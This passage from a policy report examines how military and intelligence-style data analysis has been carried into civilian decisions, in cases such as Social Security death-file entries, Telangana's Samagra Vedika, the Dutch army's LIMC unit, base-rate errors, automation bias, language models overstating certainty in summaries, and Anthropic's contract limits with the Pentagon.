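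Schofield also says that in late April 2025 DHS sent a second list, of 2.7 million people. A colleague checked a random sample of 25 and found that most were citizens or lawful permanent residents and only two records seemed to need further investigation. Schofield says he then overheard a call in which Jon Koval, who had moved to DHS from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, explained the list's purpose. People on it would either leave the country or go to an office to prove they were alive, and immigration officers could detain them. The Miami Herald reported that the agency denied planning to list 2.7 million people as dead. Schofield knew of no such entries when he left in October 2025.

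Courts have ruled on the related question of whether DOGE staff could access the agency's data. A union and other groups had sued before the death entries were made, and Judge Ellen Hollander restricted access in March 2025. In April, according to The Independent, she asked the agency's acting head to explain in court the use of the death file, but the government did not produce him. The Supreme Court suspended her injunction that June, according to Mealey's *En Banc 4th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Suit Over DOGE Access* (2026).

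In April 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the injunction by nine votes to six. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland allowing the plaintiffs to gather evidence, summarises the ruling. Nine appeal judges agreed that the plaintiffs could sue, but the majority found that they had not shown irreparable harm. It also called the government's corrections to its earlier statements about DOGE "alarming".

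The government asked Hollander to withdraw the order. The Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) argued that the agency no longer had a DOGE team and that the lawsuit was about access to data, not its alleged misuse. Hollander (2026) refused on 26 June in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*. The evidence may show more about the death entries, but none of these rulings decides whether the entries were lawful.

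### Following stimulus and pandemic money

The death file is normally useful because it stops payments to people who have died. Intelligence-style analysis can help with other kinds of fraud, and the US government has tried it on a large scale with fewer complaints.

In February 2009 Congress set up the Recovery Accountability and Transparency Board to oversee an economic stimulus package of about $787 billion. The board opened an operations centre where analysts used link analysis software, including Palantir's, to check companies that received the money. An analyst might start with a contractor's name and search other records for the same address, phone number or directors. If a company that the government had barred from contracts reappeared under a new name at its old address, the software would show the link. The board had adopted an intelligence tool and way of working, but its analysts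 searched business and government records, not intelligence files.

Officials reported little fraud in the stimulus programme and credited the analysis in part. The result can't be attributed to the software alone, because recipients also had to publish regular reports on their spending, and nobody knows how much fraud went undetected. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the centre had been useful to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. It warned that smaller offices would struggle to replace the service. The board still closed that September, and the Treasury, which could have taken over the centre, decided that doing so would not be cost-effective.

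Congress created a successor, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, in March 2020, and the committee opened its own analytics centre the following year. By then the government had paid out much of the emergency money. In January 2023 the committee reported that borrowers had used 69,323 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic loans. The Social Security Administration had either never issued these numbers or had a different name or date of birth on record for them. The committee found them with ordinary data matching, not link analysis or a learned model, and the same check would have been more useful before the government paid. Congress has since extended the committee's term to 2034.

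The main safeguard in both programmes was that a match started an investigation but did not itself stop a payment. The committee described the loans as potentially fraudulent rather than proven fraud, because a typing error can also produce a mismatch. An inspector general's staff then had to look for evidence strong enough for court, where a wrongly suspected company could contest it.

A 1988 law generally requires federal agencies to verify a computer match independently and notify the person before cutting a benefit because of it. A 2016 law exempts inspectors general from the rules on computer matching so that they can pursue fraud faster. The exemption is easier to justify when investigators use the matches only as leads, because a person still checks them before a benefit is cut. People would lose that check if a benefits office began to suspend payments automatically on the basis of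 the same matches.

### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

The Indian state of Telangana used linked records to decide who could receive subsidised food. Its system, Samagra Vedika, reportedly grew out of a database that police in Hyderabad, the state capital, had built to profile residents. Because that origin is in policing rather than defence or intelligence, the case shows only what can happen when a tool for investigating people is used to decide eligibility.

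Samagra Vedika draws on around thirty government databases and joins each person's records by entity resolution, as Gotham does. If the combined record shows a car or a large property, the state may judge the household too well off for a food card. Supporters say this removes ineligible and duplicate claimants cheaply. India's finance ministry praised the system in its economic survey for 2018–19.

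In January 2024 Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, reported that a widow had lost her food card because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, without giving notice. Some of these decisions may not have come from Samagra Vedika, which the state introduced partway through that period.

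After India's Supreme Court ordered new checks in 2022, 491,899 people asked the state to review their cases. When the journalists obtained the figures, officials had processed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 of those households, about 7.5 per cent, eligible after all. Applying that rate to all 1.86 million cancelled cards would give roughly 140,000 wrongful cancellations, but the people who asked for a review may not be typical. Some eligible people may not have known they could ask, and people who knew they no longer qualified had little reason to.

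## What happens when armed forces analyse their own population?

In March 2020, the Dutch army began analysing how the pandemic was affecting Dutch society. For five months it sent its reports to the police and several ministries, although it had neither an order from ministers nor a statute for this work. Israel's government turned to the Shin Bet in the same month, but did so under an order from ministers and later a statute.

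### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

The army had wanted for years to practise what it calls information-driven operations, which involve collecting and analysing data quickly and, if necessary, using information to influence an opponent. On 19 March its commander ordered a new unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), to build an overview of the crisis so that the army could help civilian authorities. A day later, the officer who had to set it up added that LIMC would also be an experiment and would write reports for civilian as well as military decisions.

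The fullest account is *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought"), by the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, an independent committee chaired by Harm Brouwer. The defence minister sent it to parliament in January 2023. The committee counted 87 LIMC reports. The earliest gave infections by region and intensive care beds by hospital. From April the reports also covered arson attacks on 5G masts, pressure on food banks and young people's compliance with the rules. In June LIMC started a separate weekly report on disinformation, including stories about 5G and Bill Gates. It also issued a special report on a planned demonstration in The Hague against the coronavirus measures.

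In all, 151 people worked for LIMC at some point, many of them from an army intelligence unit. They read news sites, official statistics and other agencies' reports, and in August they used a statistical model to forecast a second wave of infections. For the disinformation reports, one analyst used commercial media monitoring software, mainly Coosto. The analyst entered search terms, and the software returned a word cloud and a count of positive, negative and neutral reactions. Such counts can come from a trained model or a simple word list, so the software may have used AI, but people chose the topics and wrote the conclusions.

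Security Management's *Leger beschuldigd van stiekem verzamelen van gegevens*, which summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, mentions a more ambitious system that the defence ministry built to predict infections or social unrest automatically. The Brouwer committee describes the second-wave forecast and four scenarios for the country that analysts tracked using a set of indicators.

NRC also found that soldiers had spent months watching groups such as the Yellow Vests and Viruswaarheid, which campaigned against the coronavirus measures, according to NL Times' *Defense secretly data mining among Dutch since start of Covid crisis* (2020). Researchers working for the committee found no sign that LIMC had searched for particular people or kept profiles of them. Both findings can be true, since an analyst can follow a group's message without keeping profiles of its members. The researchers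 counted 104 mentions of 50 people in the reports, including politicians, researchers and participants in the public debate. They could not establish how much personal data had passed through the software, because nobody had preserved the records, so their finding is stronger evidence about the reports than about the data collection behind them.

### Ninety-four addresses

In late August 2020, LIMC's mailing list had 94 addresses, about half of them outside the defence ministry. Recipients included the National Police, the national counter-terrorism coordinator (NCTV), five other ministries and the fire brigade. Everyone on the list received both weekly reports, so an official who needed hospital figures also got the army's analysis of who believed what about the virus.

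No civilian authority formally requested this work. But LIMC placed liaison officers with the national crisis teams and collected questions from them, and some organisations asked to join the mailing list, so at least some recipients wanted the reports. Under Dutch rules, a civilian body that formally asks for military help takes responsibility for the work and can use it only for its own legal tasks. Because the arrangement was informal, civilian agencies received the analysis without taking on that responsibility.

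Some of the information came from the police and went back to them. LIMC's sources included a police report on how crime was changing during the pandemic, and the police were on its mailing list. An officer could have mistaken police figures in an army report for independent confirmation, as a reader might with the second entry in the lorry driver's file.

The reports could be useful. The Brouwer committee credited LIMC with compiling information about hospitals when nobody else had an overview. An August report blamed unclear government communication, including about face masks, for leaving room for conspiracy theories, according to NL Times' *Unclear gov't communication incited Covid conspiracy theories* (2020). The reports mostly described trends rather than suspects, so they are weaker evidence of harm to individuals than the watchlist cases.

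### The lawyers who were not on the list

The Dutch constitution gives the government supreme authority over the armed forces. The army may help civilian authorities at home only if one of them asks and the defence minister, or someone acting for the minister, approves. In late February 2020, before LIMC existed, an army lawyer warned that this kind of open-source analysis needed the minister's approval. Army leaders spent the spring and summer trying to get a request from the NCTV, the police or the regional safety authorities, but none came and LIMC continued without one.

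Lawyers and policy officials who had objected did not receive the reports. Some of them were discussing a legal basis for work they thought LIMC might do in future, when LIMC was already doing it. They found out in July, when a report reached the defence ministry through an official at the interior ministry. The military intelligence service was also critical, because it saw LIMC as another competitor, according to Computable's summary of documents that NRC later obtained.

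The two sides met on 26 August. Nobody took formal minutes, and participants left with different ideas about whether LIMC had to stop. The next day LIMC stopped sending reports outside the ministry, except to at most three addresses, but it kept collecting information.

NRC published its investigation on 15 November. The ministry replied in a press release that LIMC kept to the law, but internal emails show that senior officials already knew it had no legal basis. On 27 November the minister halted the collection and analysis. In a later debate in the lower house of parliament, the MP Salima Belhaj accused the ministry of running a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment.

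### Unlawful even without personal data

The defence ministry's data protection officer, the Functionaris voor Gegevensbescherming Defensie (2021), reported first, finding that LIMC had unintentionally collected personal data as "bycatch" and had no legal basis for doing so. LIMC had also skipped the required privacy impact assessment and left the work out of the ministry's register of data processing. The analyst who ran the monitoring software used a private laptop. Staff had included the names of public figures because they had received wrong advice that the GDPR allowed it. A name on a public website is still personal data, and an organisation needs a legal basis to collect it.

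The Brouwer committee went further and concluded that LIMC's work would have been unlawful even without personal data, because the army had in effect deployed itself inside the country. Some in the army argued that LIMC was only building the awareness soldiers need before a deployment. The committee rejected this because the reports had gone to outsiders from the beginning and answered civilian questions. It also had difficulty seeing how stories about Bill Gates were relevant to the army's readiness.

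Dutch law applies the GDPR to the armed forces, except for the intelligence services and for operations that the minister exempts. The minister had not exempted LIMC, so ordinary data protection law applied to its work throughout. The work stopped only after a newspaper wrote about it. Narrowing the exemptions would not have helped here, because the army's leaders did not follow the rules that already applied or take their lawyers' warnings seriously enough.

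The committee did not object in principle to army analysts helping civilian agencies, provided that the agency formally requests it, the minister approves it, and the work stays within the agency's own powers. The last condition resembles the German test for intelligence transfers, since it prevents the police from using soldiers to do what the police may not do themselves. The committee had some sympathy for LIMC's first months, but thought the army should have stopped it once it turned to disinformation and still had no legal basis.

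The army closed LIMC in March 2022 and formed its remaining staff into a group to prepare a successor. The government has since proposed a law on military readiness, the Tweede Kamer's *Regels over de gereedstelling van de krijgsmacht (Wet op de defensiegereedheid)* (2026). The bill would make gathering knowledge of the "operational environment" part of the minister's duty, and it defines that environment as having physical, virtual and cognitive dimensions. In Dutch military thinking, the cognitive dimension includes people's emotions, beliefs and prejudices. The bill also defines a category of large data sets in which most of the people are irrelevant to the ministry's work, which suggests that the ministry expects to handle such data.

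The Raad van State (2026), which advises the government on legislation, reviewed the bill in March. It accepted the general approach but wanted parts of the bill and its explanation changed. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel (2025) had criticised an earlier draft as preparation for war, noting that the ministry also wanted more room to process personal data. The clause on the operational environment could provide a basis for some of what LIMC did to train and prepare. The clause does not itself authorise the army to send reports to the police, so sending them through a mailing list like LIMC's would probably still require a formal request.

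LIMC was set up in an emergency, with an unclear mandate. Its staff treated public posts as largely free to use, and it sent reports to agencies that had not formally asked for them. Parts of this pattern also appear in Britain, Canada and the United States.

### Britain's 77th Brigade

The British Army created the 77th Brigade in 2015 to specialise in information operations, including influencing opinion abroad. In April 2020 General Nick Carter, then head of the armed forces, said at a government press conference that the brigade was helping to counter false information about Covid-19. It supported the Rapid Response Unit, a Cabinet Office team that monitored news and social media. The Dutch case arose from the same emergency, but in Britain ministers had openly acknowledged the work and the army was helping a civilian team.

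In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, in which an anonymous former member of the brigade said his team had monitored posts by ordinary people in Britain who were worried about the pandemic or critical of the government. He said staff knew that a military unit should not watch domestic dissent, so they treated an account as possibly foreign unless its owner gave a real name and nationality. Since many people give neither, that rule would exclude very few British users.

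The government replied that its teams had used public data to assess trends in disinformation and had not targeted individuals. The Ministry of Defence has also denied that the brigade targets British citizens. These denials don't directly contradict the former soldier, because an analyst can collect a thousand Britons' posts to study a rumour without targeting any of them. The data protection officer found that LIMC had collected data in much this way, and that doing so still broke the law. No British inquiry comparable to the Brouwer committee has published findings on the brigade, so the central allegation still depends on one unnamed witness.

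### Canada's two projects

In July 2020, a press article about the Canadian army's information operations alarmed officials at the Dutch defence ministry, and a senior official asked whether the Dutch forces were doing anything similar. According to the Brouwer committee, staff replied in a memo that the army was not influencing the Dutch public, but that LIMC had prepared to do so in case somebody asked it to. The memo reached the head of the armed forces but was not passed on.

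In April 2020, Canada's military operations command drew up a plan to shape public opinion during the pandemic, using methods the forces had developed for Afghanistan. General Jonathan Vance, then the head of the armed forces, stopped it and asked a retired general, Daniel Gosselin, to investigate. Gosselin's report, which the *Ottawa Citizen* obtained in 2021, found that the command had not sought government approval and had dismissed colleagues' concerns. Some officers, like the Dutch army, saw the pandemic as a chance to gain experience.

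The second project is closer to LIMC. Military intelligence staff in Ontario collected public social media posts while soldiers were working in care homes. The *Ottawa Citizen* reported that they also compiled information on peaceful Black Lives Matter gatherings and their leaders. It also reported that a military team gave the provincial government a report on public criticism of the government's handling of the homes. Officers said they needed the information for the mission. That is plausible for information about threats to the homes, but much less so for criticism of the provincial government.

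Canada fits the pattern closely. In an internal document of June 2021, the acting head of the forces and the defence ministry's top civil servant acknowledged that staff had, without authority, conducted information operations at home and produced reports that seemed to involve monitoring Canadians. Like the Dutch case, this became public largely through the press, although the Canadian military had itself stopped the influence plan before the press reported on it.

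### TALON

The Pentagon had a similar affair more than a decade earlier. In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it introduced the Threat and Local Observation Notice, or TALON, a short report of anything suspicious near a military base. The reports, often unverified, went into a database run by a counterintelligence agency. Pooling them makes sense for base security, because a stranger photographing a gate may matter only when someone sees that he has photographed three others.

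In December 2005 NBC News obtained part of the military threat database, which listed dozens of anti-war meetings and protests. One entry was about activists who had met at a Quaker meeting house in Florida to plan a protest against military recruitment in schools. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained further records and later counted at least 186 protests. People wrote the reports, and no machine-learning model selected them. Some of the tips came from a civilian agency, the Department of Homeland Security, which had passed on emails announcing protests.

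TALON had a clearer mandate than LIMC. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency could lawfully collect the reports to protect its forces, but had failed to review within 90 days whether it should keep information about Americans. A review deadline suits tips well because it requires someone to check them, and most turn out to be harmless. In this case nobody checked, and reports of protests stayed in the database alongside reports of real threats.

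The Pentagon closed its TALON database in September 2007, saying that the reports had lost much of their analytical value. Reports of threats to bases would go to an FBI system instead, so a soldier's observation now went directly to a civilian law enforcement agency.

### The American deployments of 2025–2026

In June 2025 President Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids, and he later sent the Guard to other cities. The deployments made it more likely that soldiers would pass images or analysis to police and immigration officers, but there is little public evidence that they did.

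In 2020, National Guard surveillance planes flew over protests in Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington and a suburb of Sacramento. The Air Force's inspector general found that the cameras could not identify individuals, but that the Guard should have obtained the defence secretary's approval. These flights are a better precedent than CBP's Predator drone flights over the Los Angeles protests in support of immigration officers, which did not involve sharing military output because CBP is a civilian agency.

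The National Guard also studied public opinion during the Washington deployment. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* described internal Guard documents, sent to the newspaper by mistake, that assessed what people were saying online about the troops and found much of it negative. Troops patrolling a city have an obvious interest in knowing whether residents are hostile, and so far this looks like the use LIMC's defenders had in mind. The documents don't show that the Guard gave the assessments to police.

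Reports that the US Army can predict protests need similar caution. In 2018 the technology site Motherboard described Army-funded research that used tweets to forecast demonstrations after the 2016 election. Armies fund much research that they never use, and no public evidence connects this work to the troops in Los Angeles or Washington.

The most relevant court order came on 2 September 2025, when Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the Los Angeles deployment had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, mainly because soldiers had set up traffic blockades and helped control crowds. His order also barred troops in California from collecting evidence or acting as informants for civilian law enforcement, unless a legal exception applied. One possible exception is the 1981 statute that lets the military share information from its normal operations. An appeals court put the order on hold within days, leaving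 unsettled whether a soldier who forwards drone footage of a protest is acting as an informant or only sharing what he happened to see.

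## Why do results that suit intelligence work go wrong in civilian decisions?

Proper authorisation, which the Dutch army lacked, can make a transfer lawful, but it doesn't make the result accurate enough for its new use. The same evidence can justify an intelligence service in flagging someone without justifying a benefits office in penalising them. This is partly because the people these systems look for are rare and the two bodies' mistakes have different consequences.

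### Rare targets

Suppose a system flags 90 per cent of the people it is looking for and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. How far anyone should trust a flag depends on the *base rate*, the share of targets among the people the system examines. Bayes' rule gives the share of flagged people who really are targets, known as the *positive predictive value*:

positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

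Here p is the base rate, s is the share of targets the system catches, and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. The table applies the rule to two groups, each with 100 targets.

| | 1,000 pre-selected people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Others flagged | 9 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 0.9% |

The system is equally accurate in both settings, but the starting odds differ. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a target by 90, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9,999 into only 1 to 111. Intelligence analysts start with the higher odds because they have already narrowed the pool, for example to people in contact with a known armed group. A civilian agency that runs the same software on every traveller or claimant starts with the lower odds.

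epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by a digital rights group, makes the same point about the booking data that airlines give to governments. Its imaginary system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, yet it flags 9,999 innocent people along with 99 terrorists.

Supporters of data mining consider this kind of criticism naive. Taipale (2007), the director of a research organisation on security and technology, told a US Senate committee that many critics of false positives misunderstood how counter-terrorism agencies could use the technique. Even the results in the second column are impressive as a way of sorting, because analysts can set aside 99 per cent of the population and still keep 90 of the 100 targets. A second, equally accurate test based on unrelated evidence would leave 81 targets and about 100 other people, so 45 per cent of the remaining flags would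 be right. This works only if the evidence is unrelated and nobody acts on the first list before the second test.

### The cost of being wrong

How sure an agency should be before it acts depends on what its mistakes cost. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against the wrong person, a false positive, and C_FN the cost of missing a target. If someone has probability p of being a target, acting costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and doing nothing costs p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

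p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

When an analyst is deciding whether to open a file, an unnecessary look might do 1 unit of harm and a missed courier 99, so the threshold for opening it is a 1 per cent probability. When a benefits office is deciding whether to stop someone's rent money, a wrongful suspension might do 9 units of harm, because the tenant could be evicted, while a month of undeserved payments might do 1. The threshold for stopping the money is then 90 per cent. A 30 per cent probability would justify opening a file on the lorry driver from the first section, but not stopping his housing support.

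These costs are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. The claimant bears most of the harm from a wrongful suspension, while the office bears the loss from an overpayment, so an office that counts only its own losses will suspend payments too readily.

An intelligence service that flags everyone whose estimated chance of being guilty is above 1 per cent is working sensibly, even if most of those people are innocent. If it gives a benefits office only their names, the office adopts the 1 per cent threshold without knowing it.

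The rule also requires a real probability, and it is not known whether the driver's 0.81 or ELITE's address score is one. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 after face recognition returned a "93 percent match" between him and a suspect in a town about 300 miles from his home. Such a figure normally measures how similar two images are, and a large enough database will contain several people who look much like the suspect.

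### People the system was not tested on

A probability that is correct for one population can be badly wrong for another. Suppose that among the 1,000 pre-selected people, 30 per cent of those with a certain score turned out to be couriers. Among the million, where couriers are a thousand times rarer, only about 0.04 per cent of people with that score would be couriers, or one in 2,600.

Even that calculation holds only if innocent people in the new population score much like those in the old one. The courier model might wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary phone users but 20 per cent of long-distance lorry drivers. If a border agency ran it on 50,000 drivers, it would get about 10,000 false flags instead of the 500 expected from the original test.

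The agency could find this out by testing the model on a sample of its own cases before using it. The agency would quickly see how many harmless drivers the model flags, but measuring how many couriers the model catches would be much harder, because the agency may not know of any.

### How "possible" becomes "is"

The watchlist entry for the lorry driver kept the word "possible" but left out the score and the cut-off. The next person to summarise it may drop "possible" too. People often drop such qualifiers when they summarise. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that the media overstate around 30 per cent of the scientific findings they report.

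Language models now do some of this summarising, including of tips from the public to US immigration authorities. Belem and colleagues asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. They used another model, checked against 129 human judges, to decide whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Averaged over the tasks, the models changed the certainty of 30 to 49 per cent of sentences, and the figure reached 75 per cent when they turned a scientific finding into news. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it.

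Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. Larger models did not solve the problem. When the researchers told the models to preserve certainty, overstatement and understatement roughly balanced out, but about 40 per cent of the scientific rewrites still changed the level of certainty. The rates for whole medical reports were only 2 to 5 per cent, though the researchers have not fully validated that measure.

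Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three models on a task closer to a transfer between agencies, summarising clinical documents for the next clinician. The 1,200 documents contained 9,184 statements such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of" a disease. The models left out roughly half. Of the statements they kept, they preserved the stated level of certainty in 43 to 46 per cent and turned about two in five into flat assertions. When the models were explicitly told to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the best result was about 63 per cent.

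These figures are approximate because software picked out the statements, and reviewers found it correct 82 per cent of the time. About a third of the statements were also plain negatives, not expressions of doubt. Neither study used intelligence reports, and newer models may do better. But like radiology reports, intelligence assessments use small differences in wording to show how strong the evidence is, so an agency should test whether a model keeps those differences before using it to summarise assessments.

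People attach different probabilities to words such as "unlikely", so keeping the original words is not always enough. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models ranked such words in the same order as people do, but that a few models converted between words and numbers no more consistently than chance. An entry reading "about 3 in 10, based on forty known cases, file not yet reviewed" would be harder to misread than "possible courier".

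### Copies and missing feedback

Errors can survive in copies of a record, as they did in Rahinah Ibrahim's case. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, a solicitor's account (Gould, 2026), describes a British case in which police held Choudhury's photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Face recognition then matched it to CCTV footage of a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes, although Choudhury lived more than 100 miles away in Southampton and the photograph was over four years older than the crime. No military or intelligence system was involved, but a watchlist entry could survive in the same way.

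An officer can also mistake a copied record for a second source. In the group of a million people, one flag means a 0.9 per cent chance that someone is a target. An officer who finds the same flag in two databases and treats the records as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 90 twice and get 45 per cent. That would be correct for two independent tests, but here the second record is a copy, so the chance is still 0.9 per cent. To avoid this mistake, the officer needs to know where each record came from, but intelligence services often remove this detail to protect their sources.

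Secrecy also stops the service from learning that it was wrong, because the people who could report the mistake often don't know where the flag came from. Israel's phone tracking was unusual because the authorities could partly measure its mistakes through virus tests and appeals.

Partial feedback can be misleading. If the service counts the driver's entry "stopped, counter-terrorism check" as confirmation and trains its next model on it, that model will be more likely to flag drivers like him. And if the police search only people who have been flagged, nobody learns how many couriers the model misses. The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) set out a framework for evaluating counter-terrorism data mining, but no such framework can work unless evaluators learn the outcomes.

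### Do people correct a wrong result?

Both the EU's Law Enforcement Directive and the Dutch intelligence act rely on a human to catch such errors. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people defer too readily to a computer's advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this in a national security setting with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI system then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

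Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make officials more likely to defer to it, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone. These rates also include cases where changing the answer was the right thing to do.

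Participants were more willing to follow a human analyst than an AI system when the survey described both as thoroughly tested and trained. An officer may likewise defer to a watchlist entry because it comes from an intelligence service, whether or not a machine produced it. But the participants were members of the public making very quick decisions, so the exact rates may not apply to trained officials.

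Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about food benefits. Most of the caseworkers also saw a chatbot's suggested answers. On the questions where the researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38 per cent correctly. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 per cent, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5 per cent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds.

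The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and how accurate they thought it was had almost no correlation (0.04) with how accurate it was. These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and a chatbot's answer differs from a risk score, but a benefits officer who sees only a security marker has even less information to judge it by.

Other professionals also reject some AI advice, but how often people disagree with a system does not show whether they disagree in the right cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, found that about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany followed AI advice on hiring and lending in 55 per cent of cases. They followed it equally often whether or not it was biased. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations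 70 per cent of the time, and others in which judges often overrode such recommendations.

The best evidence that people can use a score well comes from American child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 cases, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more cases overall or follow the score mechanically.

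These teams had advantages that the recipient of an intelligence flag usually lacks. They knew which records the score was based on and could read them. They also had the details of the latest report, which the model did not use, and about five people discussed each case. The score seems to have helped by drawing their attention to changes in a family's circumstances. The teams used it mainly to decide where to send an investigator, so a high score alone did not take a child from its parents.

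### "It's only a lead"

Agencies often defend a mistaken flag by saying that it was only a lead and that whoever treated it as proof is to blame. Detroit's police chief, James White, made a similar argument in 2023 after his officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. According to Biometric Update, he said face recognition had done what it was designed to do, and his department blamed the photo line-up that followed. The argument is sound in principle, since a 30 per cent probability is a good reason to look further, and the child protection trial shows that professionals can use a score this way.

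Police often fail to investigate face recognition matches before making arrests. Washington Post reporters examined eight wrongful arrests that followed such matches. According to Fortune (2025), officers had failed to check alibis in six of the cases and to collect key evidence in five. Only 23 of the police departments the reporters studied had kept detailed enough records to show whether officers corroborated matches. Biometric Update reports that 15 of those 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These findings show that calling a result a lead doesn't ensure that anyone investigates it. However, they concern ordinary police systems, and the eight arrests can't show how often matches are wrong because they were all known failures.

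The defence holds if someone checks the flag against independent evidence before it harms anybody, and can see what the flag is based on. A photo line-up often isn't independent evidence. The software picks a man because he resembles the suspect, the police place him among others who resemble the suspect less, and the witness naturally chooses him. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. A receipt showing the man was in another city would be independent, because the software had no part in producing it.

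The timing matters because a lead can do harm before anyone decides whether it is true, as it did to the lorry driver. If the benefits office keeps paying him while it checks the marker, a mistake wastes some staff time. If it stops the payments first, he goes without the money until someone corrects the mistake.

The reviewer also needs enough information and freedom to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, showing them its confidence and limits when they decide, and making sure that overriding it does not hurt their careers. Secrecy makes this difficult after an output transfer, when neither the analyst nor the caseworker sees the whole case. A reviewer with security clearance could examine both sides, much as the Dutch national prosecutor can inspect the material behind an intelligence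 notice. If nobody may see the basis for a flag, the benefits office should disregard it and decide on its own evidence.

Checking also takes time. If each of the 10,089 flags in the group of a million took two hours to check, about twelve people would spend a year on the work and find 90 targets. An agency with two people for the job will be tempted to ignore the flags or act on them unchecked. It would do better to ask for fewer, stronger flags, even if it then missed more targets.

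Stricter rules can reduce the number of searches. Detroit tightened its face recognition policy under a 2024 settlement, and its searches have fallen by 91 per cent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an automatically generated summary. The remaining searches may be no more accurate, but officers have far fewer matches to check.

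Emergencies are the main exception to checking first. If a flag suggests that a passenger about to board a plane is carrying a bomb, security staff should stop him even if the probability is small and check immediately afterwards, because missing a real bomb would do far more harm than a delay. Housing support claims are almost never that urgent, so the office can finish its checks before it stops the money.

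## Can suppliers' contract terms keep military AI out of domestic surveillance?

Most checks that could catch a mistaken result depend on the receiving agency, which often can't see what produced the result. A supplier could act earlier by selling AI to the armed forces on condition that they don't use it to watch their own population. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, set such a condition for the Pentagon, and in 2026 courts issued two conflicting rulings in the dispute over it.

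### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They later received Claude Gov, a special version with looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 the terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own.

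These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or the press.

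Anthropic also planned a tool transfer of Claude Gov to civilian agencies, although it did so publicly. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic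 as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

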